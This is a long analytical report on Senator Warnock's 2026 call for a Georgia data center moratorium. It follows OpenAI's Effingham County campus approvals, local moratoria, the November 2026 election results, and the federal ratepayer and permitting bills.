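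The size of the discount is a stronger objection. OpenAI would pay half its tax, so if it pays about $870 million, local governments give up about the same amount, nearly 11 times the $80 million community fund. The deal would probably fail Warnock's condition if abatements were judged by their size. It could pass only if his office decided that a net gain for the county was enough, but then almost any abatement could pass, since officials rarely approve one they expect to lose money on.

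### The site plan

The county could not vote on the site plan until the Coastal Regional Commission, a regional planning body, finished its DRI review. The commission released its final report on 26 August, two days before Warnock's visit. It identified concerns about wetlands, floodplains, stormwater, wildlife and water quality, and advised the county to study the effects on drainage and flooding, according to the Effingham Herald.

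The county may decline to follow the recommendations in a DRI report, and most of the environmental concerns fall outside the site plan review. Commissioners could therefore approve the site plan and leave the questions about flooding for later.

The plan came up for a vote on 3 November, Election Day, about seven weeks later than Callanan had expected. Commissioner Roger Burdette, who was on the ballot that day, moved to postpone the decision after a long exchange with OpenAI's representative. The Statesboro Herald reported that he wanted assurances that the company would build a 20-foot earth berm. The other commissioners all agreed to the postponement.

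OpenAI returned two weeks later with a revised plan that extended the 20-foot berm and a planted buffer meant to dampen sound, and divided the campus into six buildings instead of four without adding floor space. Burdette said the new version put him "much more at ease" (Van Brimmer, 2026, *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast*). Commissioners approved the plan unanimously on 17 November.

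The delay suggests that commissioners had more influence than the zoning rules implied. OpenAI's plan already met the county's design standards, and Van Brimmer reported that officials had challenged the company to exceed them. A berm, however, does not set a limit on noise. It can block some sound from equipment near the ground, but it works less well for rooftop equipment and low-frequency hum.

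Opponents filled the chamber on 17 November and shouted "shame, shame." Barbara Crowder, an 89-year-old resident, told commissioners that approving the project was "a sin, a big sin." Burdette replied that he often hears from constituents who support OpenAI, and cited the free school meals and the promised tax relief as reasons. He may be right about that support, but he gave no numbers.

#### Approvals still needed

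The site plan was the second of three county reviews. OpenAI plans to start construction in early 2027, and preparation of the site is already under way. The known steps that remained after the vote were:

- **Development plan:** The county will check the detailed design against its rules on wetlands and stormwater and other applicable laws.
- **Land-disturbance permits:** OpenAI needs these for major earthmoving, and the county will consider them alongside the development plan.
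- **Noise study:** The company must submit one before construction, according to Callanan.
- **Federal wetlands permit:** The project involves filling 72 acres of wetlands. As of 5 December 2026, it is unclear whether federal officials have issued the permit.

Residents' lawsuits over the zoning and the land sale could also interrupt the schedule. The development plan is the last of the county's three reviews, so it is probably the commissioners' best remaining chance to turn OpenAI's informal promises about noise and lighting into written requirements.

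### Effingham's proposed moratorium

The idea of a county moratorium predates Warnock's call, though he may have drawn attention to it. Commissioner Beth Helmly asked for a discussion of "a moratorium on further data centers" at the early August meeting where Rahn denied the secret deals, and she raised it again at the public workshop on 29 August.

On 15 September, Effingham County commissioners discussed changing the county's data center rules, and staff aimed to bring the issue back in November, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Considers New Data Center Regulations* (2026). In October, the commissioners advanced a zoning update while residents asked for stricter rules and a possible moratorium, according to the newspaper's *Effingham County Faces Calls for Stricter Data Center Rules* (2026).

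The moratorium was one of two proposals that reached the commission on 17 November, the day it approved OpenAI's site plan. It would apply only to future data centers. Commissioners tabled it until January 2027, saying they needed to hear from the county's cities and let their attorneys refine the wording. The cities' views matter because a county moratorium would not normally apply inside Rincon or Guyton.

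The other proposal would make data centers a conditional use, as Helmly had suggested in August, so the county would have to consider each future data center at a public meeting before approving it. Project Camellia needed no special review, which helped officials negotiate the deal in private. The change would address much of Warnock's complaint about hearings without halting construction. Commission rules require a second meeting for such a change, so a vote was due on 3 December. As of 5 December 2026, the outcome is unclear.

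Commissioners said they were unaware of any additional data centers, according to the Statesboro Herald. But they might not know about one, because the IDA can negotiate under an NDA, as it did with OpenAI. Waiting until January poses little risk to the county if no more are coming, but a developer who applied before the new rules took effect might be able to claim the right to build under the old ones.

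### The November elections

Three county commission seats were contested in November, according to headlines in the Effingham Herald. In District 2, Burdette defended his record against his challenger, Ainsworth, who called for change. In District 3, Commissioner Jamie DeLoach, who had spoken in favor of the project in July, faced Hoffman, and the two disagreed about the data center and growth. In District 5, Kieffer and Daniels disagreed about taxes and growth.

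As of 5 December 2026, coverage of the data center does not name the winners of the three seats. Opponents also ran a write-in candidate, who received almost 1,000 votes. Van Brimmer counted the campaign among the opponents' efforts that mostly failed. Write-in candidates are at a disadvantage because voters have to remember their names, so the total is a poor measure of how many people opposed the data center.

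County voters also decided two tax referendums, approving property tax relief and rejecting a special purpose local option sales tax (SPLOST), which pays for public construction projects. The defeat left $200 million of projects without funding, according to headlines accompanying the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Approves OpenAI Site Plan, Tables Moratorium* (2026).

Without a poll, there is no way to separate the motives behind the sales tax vote. Some voters may have wanted to punish officials for keeping the deal secret, while others may have assumed that OpenAI's money would pay for the projects. People who simply wanted lower taxes would have voted the same way on both questions.

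The result adds to the demands on the OpenAI money. The IDA's agreement allows up to $90 million for roads, sewers and similar work, less than half the cost of the unfunded projects. If the county uses that money to reduce property taxes, it will have less for the projects the sales tax would have funded.

### Moratoria already in place

Warnock's call came amid a series of local moratoria, some of which preceded it. Bloomingdale, Garden City, Bulloch County and Camden County had all acted by the time Savannah's council considered its own moratorium, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The newspaper linked the activity along the coast to OpenAI's announcement on 22 July and to a data center feasibility study that became public in Jesup on 12 August. Garden City adopted its six-month moratorium in June, before either event, citing data centers' demand for power and water,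 their noise, and the few jobs they provide for the space they occupy, according to The Current GA's *The Tide* (2026).

Inland governments had similar reasons. Warner Robins adopted a six-month moratorium on 20 July because its zoning code did not define data centers or regulate where they could be built, according to HHJ's *Warner Robins Council approves data center moratorium for six months*. Cobb County's commissioners had unanimously approved a moratorium in February, and Covington had stopped accepting applications until 4 July, according to the online tracker *Georgia Moratoria* (2026).

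#### Savannah

Savannah's council voted unanimously for its 155-day moratorium on 27 August, the day before Warnock spoke. The city joined about 40 other Georgia municipalities with moratoria, according to The Current GA (2026). Warnock's office had counted 24 cities and counties in July. The rise probably reflects both new moratoria and different counting methods.

Mayor Van Johnson argued that Savannah would not be immune from pressure from developers. It is unclear how much pressure there was. The city's press office said a larger data center had already approached Savannah, but Trip Tollison of the Savannah Economic Development Authority said the city had yet to attract large-scale developers. Smaller operators had looked at empty buildings in Savannah, which has several million square feet of them.

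The moratorium text on the council's agenda covers new data centers of 10 megawatts or more and the conversion of any warehouse or industrial building of at least 200,000 square feet. To stop developers from splitting a large project into small ones, it combines the capacity of data centers that have the same owner, share infrastructure or stand within 1,000 feet of each other. The moratorium ends automatically after 155 days, which would be about 29 January 2027 if the mayor signed it on the day of the vote. The council may extend it once, by up to 60 days.

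Savannah's moratorium allows exceptions, as Warnock's proposal does, but its rules for them are much stricter and clearer. A developer must make binding, financially backed commitments to offset the project's effects on water, electricity and roads, and must prove that refusing the exception would leave its land with no economically viable use. The city manager decides in writing, and the developer can appeal to the council. Under Warnock's proposal, good terms alone would earn an exemption, but nobody is assigned to judge them.

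The City of Savannah's moratorium also exempts new construction already under way only if the developer had a building permit and had spent substantial sums in reliance on it. If Effingham had adopted the same rule in August, Project Camellia would probably have had to wait, because OpenAI did not yet have an approved site plan, let alone a building permit. The company could have argued in court that the land's zoning and its spending gave it a right to proceed. Effingham's decision to exempt the campus from any moratorium was therefore a political choice as well as a legal precaution.

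#### Richmond Hill

As of 5 December 2026, it is unclear whether Richmond Hill, a city in Bryan County south of Savannah, had its own rules prohibiting data centers before Warnock's call. The clearest local decision came in October, when the Development Authority of Bryan County refused to sell land to a company interested in building one there, according to Bryan County News' *Development Authority will not sell land to data center developer*. A public body that owns the land can refuse a project without a moratorium. Effingham's IDA also owned its land, although it had given Broe Real Estate control over it.

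### Local decisions after the call

As of 5 December 2026, no Georgia city or county appears to have adopted a moratorium in response to Warnock. The first significant local vote after his speech was on a stricter measure, a permanent ban on data centers in Bulloch County. Commissioners rejected it 4–3 on 1 September, with the chairman breaking the tie, according to the Statesboro Herald's *County commission, by 4-3 vote with chair's tiebreaker, kills proposal* (2026).

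The commission had postponed that proposal on 4 August, so it was not a reply to Warnock either. At the meeting, Commissioner Nick Newkirk played a noise through a loudspeaker and measured it at 60 decibels from the far end of the room. He had recorded similar levels near a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The county's temporary moratorium, which commissioners had already extended to 31 December, remained in force.

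Projects can also easily fall outside a county's control, as happened in Bulloch. On 18 August, while the county moratorium was in effect, the Statesboro city council voted 3–2 to rezone almost 27 acres for a data center of about 230,000 square feet. Mayor Jonathan McCollar cast the deciding vote, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Mayor and council approve rezoning for Burkhalter data center by 3-2 vote* (2026). The city had its own ordinance, which limited size, location, noise and utility use, according to The Georgia Virtue's *Statesboro Council Approves Data Center Ordinance in 3-1 Vote*. People living just outside the city could not vote for the council that made the decision.

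DeKalb County's moratorium was due to end on 30 September. Commissioners had extended it by 100 days in June to review proposed rules, Fox 5 Atlanta's *Data center moratorium* (2026) reported. It is unclear whether they extended it again. By 12 November, one Georgia city was considering replacing its ban with restrictions that its mayor said would help keep data centers away from schools, churches and homes, according to 95.5 WSB's *As Georgia communities restrict data centers, one city considers lifting its ban* (2026).

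### What happened in Coweta County

Coweta County, southwest of Atlanta, has already been through a moratorium. In May 2025 it stopped rezonings and permits for data centers while officials rewrote the zoning code. The main project affected was Project Sail, a proposed campus on more than 800 acres of forest, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Coweta votes to turn this 800-acre forest into $17B data center campus* (2026). Neighbors formed a group called Citizens for Rural Coweta to fight the project.

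Coweta County's moratorium ended in December 2025, after the county adopted a new data center ordinance. In April 2026, commissioners approved Project Sail under the new rules. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Coweta County approves massive 'Project Sail' data center* reported that the $17 billion campus will have 4.34 million square feet of buildings and need 900 megawatts of power. The county's 2021 plan had marked the area for "Rural Places." Commissioner Jeff Fisher, one of three who voted for the project, said more data centers are coming.

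The moratorium did little more than delay the project by several months for residents who wanted to keep the forest, but it was more useful to people who could accept a data center on better terms. Coweta's rules now include the five-decibel limit on added noise, which is strict for a quiet area. Athens-Clarke County also used its moratorium to seek better terms. After adopting new rules in April, its commissioners asked for more, including a requirement that operators disclose who gets priority for power in an emergency, according to Grady Newsource's *Athens Mayor, Commissioners To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Carrie Weber raised much the same question in Effingham four months later.

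Timing made a large difference to which projects the new rules covered. Coweta stopped Project Sail before rezoning the land, so the developer had to meet the new standards. Effingham's commissioners would write their rules after approving OpenAI's site plan, and those rules would apply only to later developers.

Even a well-timed local moratorium could secure only some of Warnock's five conditions. Counties and cities can use zoning to regulate noise, lighting, buffers and stormwater, but the PSC sets Georgia Power's rates, and Savannah's ordinance expressly does not affect utility regulation. A zoning rule also would not normally stop a separate development authority from granting a tax abatement or signing an NDA. In Effingham, only the IDA itself or the General Assembly could change that.

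## Candidates and national politicians

Georgians elected a governor, a US senator and two members of the Public Service Commission on 3 November 2026, less than ten weeks after Warnock's call. Warnock was not on the ballot. Both nominees for governor had taken positions on data centers before he spoke. As of 5 December 2026, no candidate for these offices appears to have answered him directly, though some discussed a moratorium in the weeks after his call.

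### The governor's race

Keisha Lance Bottoms, the Democratic nominee and a former mayor of Atlanta, had supported a pause for more than four months when Warnock called for one. In an April interview, published as the Columbus Ledger-Enquirer's *Data Centers* while she was still competing for the nomination, she called it an opportunity for the state "to press pause." By July, Governor Kemp was calling her proposal "irresponsible," according to Capitol Beat's *Kemp touts data centers, calls AI scary but essential* (2026). Her statements after Warnock's call are therefore poor evidence that he influenced her.

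Bottoms repeated the proposal at events on 13 and 14 September. She wanted to pause new projects while state officials assessed their effects on electric bills, local utilities and nearby communities (Bluestein, 2026, *Bottoms, Jackson clash over data centers. Both have history with the industry*). In a podcast interview, she said there were "too many unknowns" and called a moratorium an "opportunity to reassess" (Bunch, 2026, *Where they stand*).

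Bottoms wanted a halt so that the state could study what to require of developers, whereas Warnock already had a list of requirements. A developer who promised everything on Warnock's list could build immediately under his plan, but would apparently have to wait until the study ended under Bottoms's.

Rick Jackson, the Republican nominee and a healthcare executive, opposed a statewide pause but set out five conditions of his own in an August op-ed, *Rick Jackson says Georgians must have voice on local data centers* (Jackson, 2026). He wrote that a project must have the support of both the local government and the community, bring a financial benefit beyond its own jobs, pay its full utility costs, make its agreements public and meet strict environmental standards. The op-ed was not a reply to Warnock, because Swartz was already calling it recent on the day of Warnock's visit.

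| Warnock's condition | Jackson's plan | Bottoms's plan during the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| No higher water or electric bills because of the data center | Almost the same; developers pay for all the infrastructure they need or provide their own | Study the effect on bills before building more |
| No sweetheart tax giveaways | Tax incentives allowed if the public can review them | No specific rule reported |
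| No NDAs | Public, enforceable agreements, but no stated ban on NDAs | No specific rule reported |
| No air or water pollution | Stricter standards, set by executive order | Study the effects on communities |
| No ambiguity around noise and light | Not mentioned | No specific rule reported |

Warnock and Jackson agree most on bills. They are further apart on secrecy than they sound. Jackson wrote that officials should never decide these matters "behind closed doors," but he required only that the terms be available for the public to review. An authority could negotiate under an NDA for nine months, publish the agreement on the day it signed, and arguably meet that requirement.

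Jackson was stricter than Warnock on local consent, which none of Warnock's five conditions requires. A developer who met all five could therefore build in a county where nearly everyone objected. The omission is strange because Warnock had just criticized a deal made without a public hearing.

Jackson wrote that data centers "must" meet his tests, so his plan was closer to Warnock's than their disagreement over the word "moratorium" suggests. Both plans would allow some projects and block others. The main difference is that Warnock would stop construction until a project qualified, but Jackson proposed no halt while the state wrote its rules.

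Project Camellia might also have failed Jackson's tests. He wanted community benefits in writing, but OpenAI's memorandum with the IDA does not include its $80 million fund. He also wanted utility costs open to review, but Georgia Power's contract with OpenAI is fully redacted. Local support is harder to judge because Effingham's commissioners backed the campus while most residents who came to meetings opposed it. Jackson did not explain how he would measure local support when residents and their government disagree.

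Jackson held a rally in Savannah on 29 August, the day after Warnock's call. The Current's *Sunday Solutions* (2026) summarized the speech as about affordability, health care and Bottoms's character, with no mention of data centers.

#### The candidates' ties to the industry

Each candidate accused the other of hypocrisy. Jackson had invested in a large data center project in Texas, and his financial disclosure listed him as the head of a company called Datahub Developers. Bottoms called on him to sell his stakes. He said the investment gave him firsthand knowledge of the industry and demanded that she name her consulting clients. She said she would once he released his own records.

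In 2018, when Bottoms was mayor, she led the Atlanta development authority that approved a seven-figure tax break for Coda, a Georgia Tech office project containing a data center. Bluestein noted that Coda's computers fit inside an office building, so the project is a poor comparison with a campus like OpenAI's. But the tax break shows that she once accepted the kind of incentive Warnock might now call a giveaway.

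Jackson's investment seems the more serious conflict of interest, because as governor he would have set standards for an industry he had invested in. His project was in another state, but Georgia's rules could still affect where developers build.

The Georgia Chamber of Commerce endorsed Jackson in September and began a six-figure advertising campaign for data centers on September 14. There is no evidence that Warnock's call prompted either decision.

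### Katie Frost's objection

Katie Frost, a Republican strategist, told Buis that a moratorium was "an easy way to just get out in front of it." She argued that it would not solve the problem unless officials had a new policy ready when "that one-year moratorium runs out."

Senator Warnock's office set no one-year limit or other end date for his moratorium, so it would not expire with nothing in its place. His conditions are also a kind of policy, because developers would have to meet them to build. Frost's point applies better to Bottoms's plan, since a pause for study helps only if somebody acts on the study.

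Georgia's recent experience partly supports her view. State lawmakers passed no data center bill in 2026, so a one-year pause could easily end without a new law. Coweta County, however, used its moratorium to write a new ordinance. A halt might even make a law more likely, because developers who cannot build have a reason to accept new rules.

One version of the objection does apply to Warnock's plan. No developer could show that it met the conditions until someone decided who would judge projects and against what limits. Until then, Georgia would in practice have the moratorium without exemptions that Frost was criticizing, with no end date.

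### The Senate race and Congress

Mike Collins, the Republican congressman running against Senator Jon Ossoff, told reporters at a Chamber of Commerce luncheon earlier in August that data centers "are local issues." Given the timing, he was almost certainly not answering Warnock. Collins also said the country was in an AI race with China, Buis reported.

Collins's argument that the country needs data centers to compete with China is in tension with his preference for local decisions, because it gives the federal government a reason to overrule counties that refuse them. The argument is also weak against a halt in one state, since developers could build in another, but it gets stronger as more states slow construction. New York had paused permits in July, and in August Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused approvals for hundreds of projects, most of them data centers, until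 grid officials completed more audits.

Support from Ossoff, a fellow Democrat, would have mattered to Warnock. As of 5 December 2026, Ossoff does not appear to have publicly backed or rejected the moratorium. There are no reports that he declined to comment, so it is unclear whether he avoided the question.

He had taken up the issue gradually. In January, Axios reported in *Georgia emerges as a battleground over AI data centers* that he had not done so "yet." On 20 April he wrote to Laura Swett, chair of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity. He asked whether technology companies' pledges to "pay their own way" were credible and enforceable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ossoff Probes Energy Impact of AI Data Centers in Georgia* (2026). Several major developers had signed such a pledge with White House backing.

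That question is close to Warnock's first condition and to his demand for guarantees, but Ossoff asked for an assessment, not a halt. His campaign was mostly about other issues, including political corruption, tariffs and cuts to Medicaid (Radcliffe, 2026, *Democrats score early win with Jon Ossoff over Mike Collins in Georgia*). He also built a sizable lead in the polls, so he had little need to take a position that might divide supporters such as construction unions and environmental groups.

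Buis and Fox 5 Atlanta both gathered politicians' views on the dispute, but neither quoted the US representative for Effingham. As of 5 December 2026, it is unclear whether the representative responded to Warnock.

### President Trump

President Donald Trump called data centers the "golden goose" and said communities that reject them risk becoming "backwards and poor." Fox 5 Atlanta included the remarks in its report on Warnock and Kemp but did not say when or where Trump made them. The quoted words do not mention Georgia or Warnock and read more like a comment on communities in general than a reply to Warnock.

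Some Georgia communities have reached the opposite economic conclusion. Garden City, for example, cited the small number of jobs when it adopted its moratorium. Trump's argument is stronger where a project brings in a lot of tax revenue, as officials expect in Effingham, but its strength also depends on how much of that revenue the local government gives up.

### The PSC candidates

Peter Hubbard, a Democrat, was defending the Public Service Commission seat he had won from Republican Fitz Johnson a year earlier, and Johnson was running to win it back. Before Warnock came to Effingham, Hubbard had asked the commission's staff to object to Georgia Power's contract with OpenAI. Johnson's views on a moratorium are unclear.

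For the other seat, Republican Josh Tolbert ran against Democrat Shelia Edwards. Tolbert argued that the PSC itself had to keep the indirect costs of data centers off household bills. He said legislation and voluntary pledges "don't comprehensively solve the problem." His goal matches the electricity part of Warnock's first condition. Warnock's other conditions are mostly outside the PSC's authority.

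Outside groups spent an unprecedented total of more than $5 million on the two races, according to *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026). Groups that Swartz described as pro-industry spent more than $3 million supporting Tolbert. Climate groups raised more than $2 million for Hubbard, Edwards and other Democrats.

### The November results

Democrats won all four contests. Bottoms beat Jackson and became the first Black woman elected governor of any US state. She had 55% of the vote in the election-night count in Duckett's *Election Results* (2026). Ossoff beat Collins with 62% in an early count reported by Radcliffe, but neither figure is final.

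Hubbard won a six-year term and Edwards won the open seat. With Alicia Johnson, whose seat was not up for election, they will give Democrats three of the PSC's five votes starting in January, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator for the first time* (2026).

Democrats also took control of the state House, according to a headline accompanying WSB-TV's *Newly elected PSC member supports data center moratorium* (2026). So Jon Burns, the Republican speaker who had been cautious about withdrawing tax breaks, will probably lose his power over bills when the new legislature meets. Republicans still control the state Senate.

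### How far the issue moved voters

Data centers were plainly unpopular in Georgia before the election. In an Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll in April, nearly 53% of likely Republican primary voters disapproved of having one in their community, and more than 75% of Democrats did. The newspaper's October poll again found that most Georgians opposed them, Hansen (2026) wrote in *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?*

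People can dislike data centers without basing their vote on them. As of 5 December 2026, no published poll appears to have measured how many Georgians chose a candidate because of data centers, or whether Warnock's call changed anyone's mind. Georgia also had no statewide or local referendums on data centers. Hansen noted that data centers did badly in ballot measures elsewhere in the country.

The PSC races are an imperfect substitute for a referendum on data centers, even though the commission deals with little that voters notice besides power bills. Democrats had already won two seats there in 2025 by more than 25 points, with data center construction and rising rates as central issues. But the commission had approved six rate increases in three years, adding a combined $43 a month to the average household's bill, and voters could have been angry about that alone.

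Advocates and consultants also describe the two issues as hard to separate. Brionté McCorkle of Georgia Conservation Voters, a group that worked to elect Democrats to the PSC, told Hansen that hostility to data centers was a proxy for concern about affordability. Before the election, political consultant Stewart Bragg told Buis that data centers might not sway voters, but that power bills, water and quality of life could.

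The two biggest races give no sign that promising a moratorium won extra votes. In counts published within minutes of each other, Ossoff, who had not endorsed a moratorium, ran seven points ahead of Bottoms, who had. This evidence is rough because the counts were incomplete, Ossoff was an incumbent, and the two Democrats had different opponents. But it suggests that a strong year for Democrats explains more of the result than any position on data centers. Still, the promise did not stop Bottoms from winning a state that Trump had carried two years earlier.

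### What the winners have said since

Edwards endorsed a moratorium the day after the election. "I think it should be longer than a year," she told WSB-TV, which linked her comment to Bottoms's proposal, not Warnock's. She said data centers needed to operate within a "guardrail." It is unclear whether she had campaigned on a moratorium.

She will not be able to impose a moratorium from the PSC, but the new majority could slow the industry by rejecting Georgia Power's contracts with large customers or making their terms more expensive. It also plans to challenge the utility's expansion of gas power for data centers, according to Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power's data center gas*. That challenge could affect both bills and air pollution, which Warnock's conditions cover. The OpenAI contract is already in effect, so the commissioners' clearest chance to protect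 households from it is the 2028 rate case, during Hubbard's new term.

Ossoff does not appear to have said anything further about a moratorium since he won.

At a conference for state legislators in Athens on 6 December, Bottoms promised an executive order pausing tax incentives for data centers and said she would urge lawmakers to repeal the sales tax exemption on data center equipment. She did not mention the moratorium, but her aides said she was still committed to it, according to Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) in *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms' first big test*.

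Unlike her campaign proposal, Bottoms's new plans address part of Warnock's condition on taxes. They may not affect the property tax abatement in Effingham, because the IDA granted it, not the state. It is also unclear how much the order could do. A governor probably cannot cancel a statutory exemption, which may be why Bottoms also wants it repealed.

The amount of revenue lost to the tax breaks is disputed. Bunch cited a state report that put the loss at $2.5 billion in 2026 alone, nearly three times what University of Georgia auditors had projected by 2030. The two estimates may count different taxes or different projects. Recovering either amount would be substantial for the state, although some developers might build elsewhere without the exemption.

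Lawyers at Eversheds Sutherland who analyzed the election's effects on data center regulation doubted that Bottoms could impose a statewide moratorium by executive action alone. They thought a temporary or narrower pause was possible, especially if the General Assembly agreed with her about resources or the cost to ratepayers.

Agreement will require some Republican votes in the state Senate. Repealing the tax exemption looks easier than passing a moratorium, because a Republican legislature passed a bill to suspend the exemption, which Kemp vetoed in 2024, and Bottoms would sign a repeal.

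## What Warnock did after the call

Before he went to Effingham, Warnock had asked federal agencies to supervise data centers more closely but had not asked anyone to stop building them. He joined Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and five other senators in a letter to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), apparently in late 2025. According to *Warnock, Markey Push Trump Admin to Shield Americans*, a release from his office, the senators asked FERC to reject plans that would spread the cost of power lines built for data centers across a whole region, and to investigate how much households already pay for transmission. The senators wrote that utilities have a guaranteed return of around 11%, which gives them a reason to build lines for data centers that may never open.

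FERC could have agreed to all of this without changing much in Georgia. Most of the letter's examples came from PJM, a 13-state grid operator that does not cover Georgia, and the PSC sets Georgia Power's household rates.

Warnock also obtained $50 million in the 2026 government funding legislation for water and energy projects in regions under pressure from new development. In *Warnock Secures $50M to Address Growing Energy and Water Demands*, another release from his office, he said this development was "bringing jobs and exciting opportunities" but also straining local resources. The sum is small, since Effingham's new river water system alone will cost ten times as much. The money also comes from taxpayers, whereas in August Warnock wanted developers to guarantee that the public would not pay.

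His third effort was about water. On 23 July, the day after OpenAI announced Project Camellia, he wrote to Lee Zeldin, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the letter (Senator Raphael Warnock's office, 2026), he accused the agency of helping data center developers avoid regulation while leaving small communities to negotiate with them alone. One data center in Georgia had asked for 9 million gallons of water a day, and local officials bargained it down to 300,000. Another, in Fayetteville, used nearly 30 million gallons without paying, partly because it had installed a connection that the local utility did not know about.

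Warnock asked the EPA to publish best practices for protecting water supplies, reply in writing and brief his office within four weeks. That deadline fell around 20 August, about a week before he visited Guyton. When he spoke there, federal officials had not responded to him or to Ossoff. As of 6 December 2026, it is unclear whether FERC or the EPA has replied since.

Warnock had already made much of the argument for a moratorium in his July letter. He warned of "a race to the bottom" between communities, a phrase he used again on 28 August, and counted the Georgia cities and counties that had paused data centers. But he did not ask for a pause himself, and he wanted guidance that would still allow "sustainable, long-term economic development." Even if both agencies had done everything he asked, developers could have kept building. His August proposal would stop them until they met his conditions,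 which also cover matters missing from the earlier letters, such as tax breaks and NDAs.

### Follow-up on the moratorium

In early September, Senator Warnock's office reissued the call with excerpts from 13 news outlets, most of them in Georgia. WRGA, a radio station in Rome, Georgia, ran the release on 5 September as *Warnock Calls for Data Center Moratorium After Visiting Open AI Sit* (2026). The new version mentioned the EPA letter again but did not mention a reply to it or give a next step, such as a bill or a meeting with state lawmakers.

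That release appears to be Warnock's latest public step on the moratorium. As of 6 December 2026, there is no sign that he has introduced a bill, written another letter or held a hearing on it, returned to Effingham, or met with OpenAI or state leaders about it. His staff may have held talks in private.

Warnock had chances to press the proposal in public. Georgians elected Bottoms, who had promised her own moratorium, as governor. Two weeks later, on 17 November, Effingham's commissioners approved OpenAI's site plan. Warnock could have written to the commissioners or to Bottoms, as he had written to the EPA.

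### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Less than three weeks after Warnock called Congress "feckless," the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, a data center bill, by 417 to 3. Nothing links the bill to his speech. Its lead sponsors were Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, and it drew on a voluntary pledge that President Trump had already promoted to technology companies and utilities.

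The bill would have required state regulators to consider a standard under which a utility's largest customers, such as data centers, pay for the grid upgrades they need. Boudreaux (2026), in *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans*, put the threshold for these customers at 100 megawatts. Regulators would have had one year to begin considering the standard and two years to finish, but they could then have rejected it.

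Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican in a close reelection race, tried to pass the bill on 17 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked it, saying Congress needed "real legislation, with real teeth," according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). Heinrich then offered his own bill, which would have forced large users to finance the grid infrastructure they need. Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, blocked that bill.

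Republicans brought the House bill back on 30 September. They needed 60 votes to begin debate and got 57. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) named the four Democrats who voted with them: Warnock, Ossoff, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota.

Warnock therefore broke with his party's leader, Chuck Schumer, who called the bill "toothless." Warnock does not appear to have explained his vote. Since the vote was only on whether to take up the bill, he may have hoped to strengthen it, or he may have thought a weak law was better than none. The second reason would fit his complaint that Congress was too slow. Ossoff had an election five weeks later and an obvious interest in voting for lower utility bills, but Warnock was not on the ballot.

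Schumer objected that a standard states may ignore would protect nobody. "They want it optional, which means zero," he said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026). Husted replied that the bill would at least force every state to consider the question, and that no stronger bill could pass before the election. He was right about the timing, but Congress approved mandatory rules two months later.

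The bill would have changed little in Georgia, because the PSC already had a similar rule for customers of that size. The bill also did not address the tax breaks, secrecy, pollution or noise that Warnock had complained about.

### The permitting bill that Congress approved

On the day the House bill failed, Heinrich was at the Capitol promoting a much broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), with Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island and Republicans Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Mike Lee of Utah. The bill would speed up federal approval of power plants, transmission lines and other infrastructure, and make data centers pay more for the power system that serves them.

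*Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* (Harder, 2026) described the bill as the senators first unveiled it. The largest change was to transmission charges. Federal policy had generally prevented regulators from charging a customer both for its share of the existing network and for the new lines it needs, but the bill would require data centers to pay for both. For example, using invented figures, a data center whose annual charges were $40 million for the existing network and $60 million for new lines would pay $100 million, instead of one amount or the other.

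New data centers of 20 megawatts or more would also have to cover the extra costs they cause elsewhere in the system, including power plants. Regulators could charge them more and use the surplus to lower other customers' bills. A data center that stopped buying electricity early would still owe the unrecovered cost of what the utility had built for it. Georgia Power's contract with OpenAI already has some protection of this kind, but the bill would put such protection into federal law, which a future PSC could not relax.

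Heinrich's office estimated that data centers would pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy (Joe Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). The estimate relies on a study by the consultancy Grid Strategies. It is national, so it is a poor guide to savings in Georgia.

A technology industry official told Harder that the rules amounted to an "unprecedented level of discriminatory treatment" of one industry. The official warned that some developers might avoid the charges by building their own power plants off the grid. That would protect other customers' bills but could worsen pollution for neighbors if the developers chose gas turbines.

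#### A difficult bill for Warnock's conditions

The bill would do more than anything else in Congress that autumn to meet Warnock's demand on electric bills, but some of its other provisions worked against the rest of his proposal. Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, supported making data centers pay their own energy bills but opposed the package. Her office told Greenwood (2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*) that the package would roll back water protections and take away communities' right to say "what is built in their backyards." Jeff Merkley of Oregon objected that it would give communities less time to challenge projects and make it easier to build data centers powered by natural gas.

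Warnock had gone to Effingham to complain that residents had no say, and one of his conditions forbids air and water pollution. If Baldwin and Merkley read the bill correctly, he had to choose between protecting household budgets and his other demands. The bill's defenders could answer that new transmission lines also carry wind and solar power, and that an electricity shortage would raise everyone's bills.

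On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to begin debate on the bill. Warnock was not among the 25 who voted no. He probably voted yes, but he may have been one of the two senators who did not vote. The Senate passed the bill 62–33 on 19 November. As of 6 December 2026, it is unclear how Warnock voted on passage or whether he commented on the bill.

The vote to debate the bill is a poor guide to the vote on passage, because some senators who were willing to debate it evidently did not support passing it. Only two Republicans opposed passage, so the other 31 votes against came from Democrats and independents.

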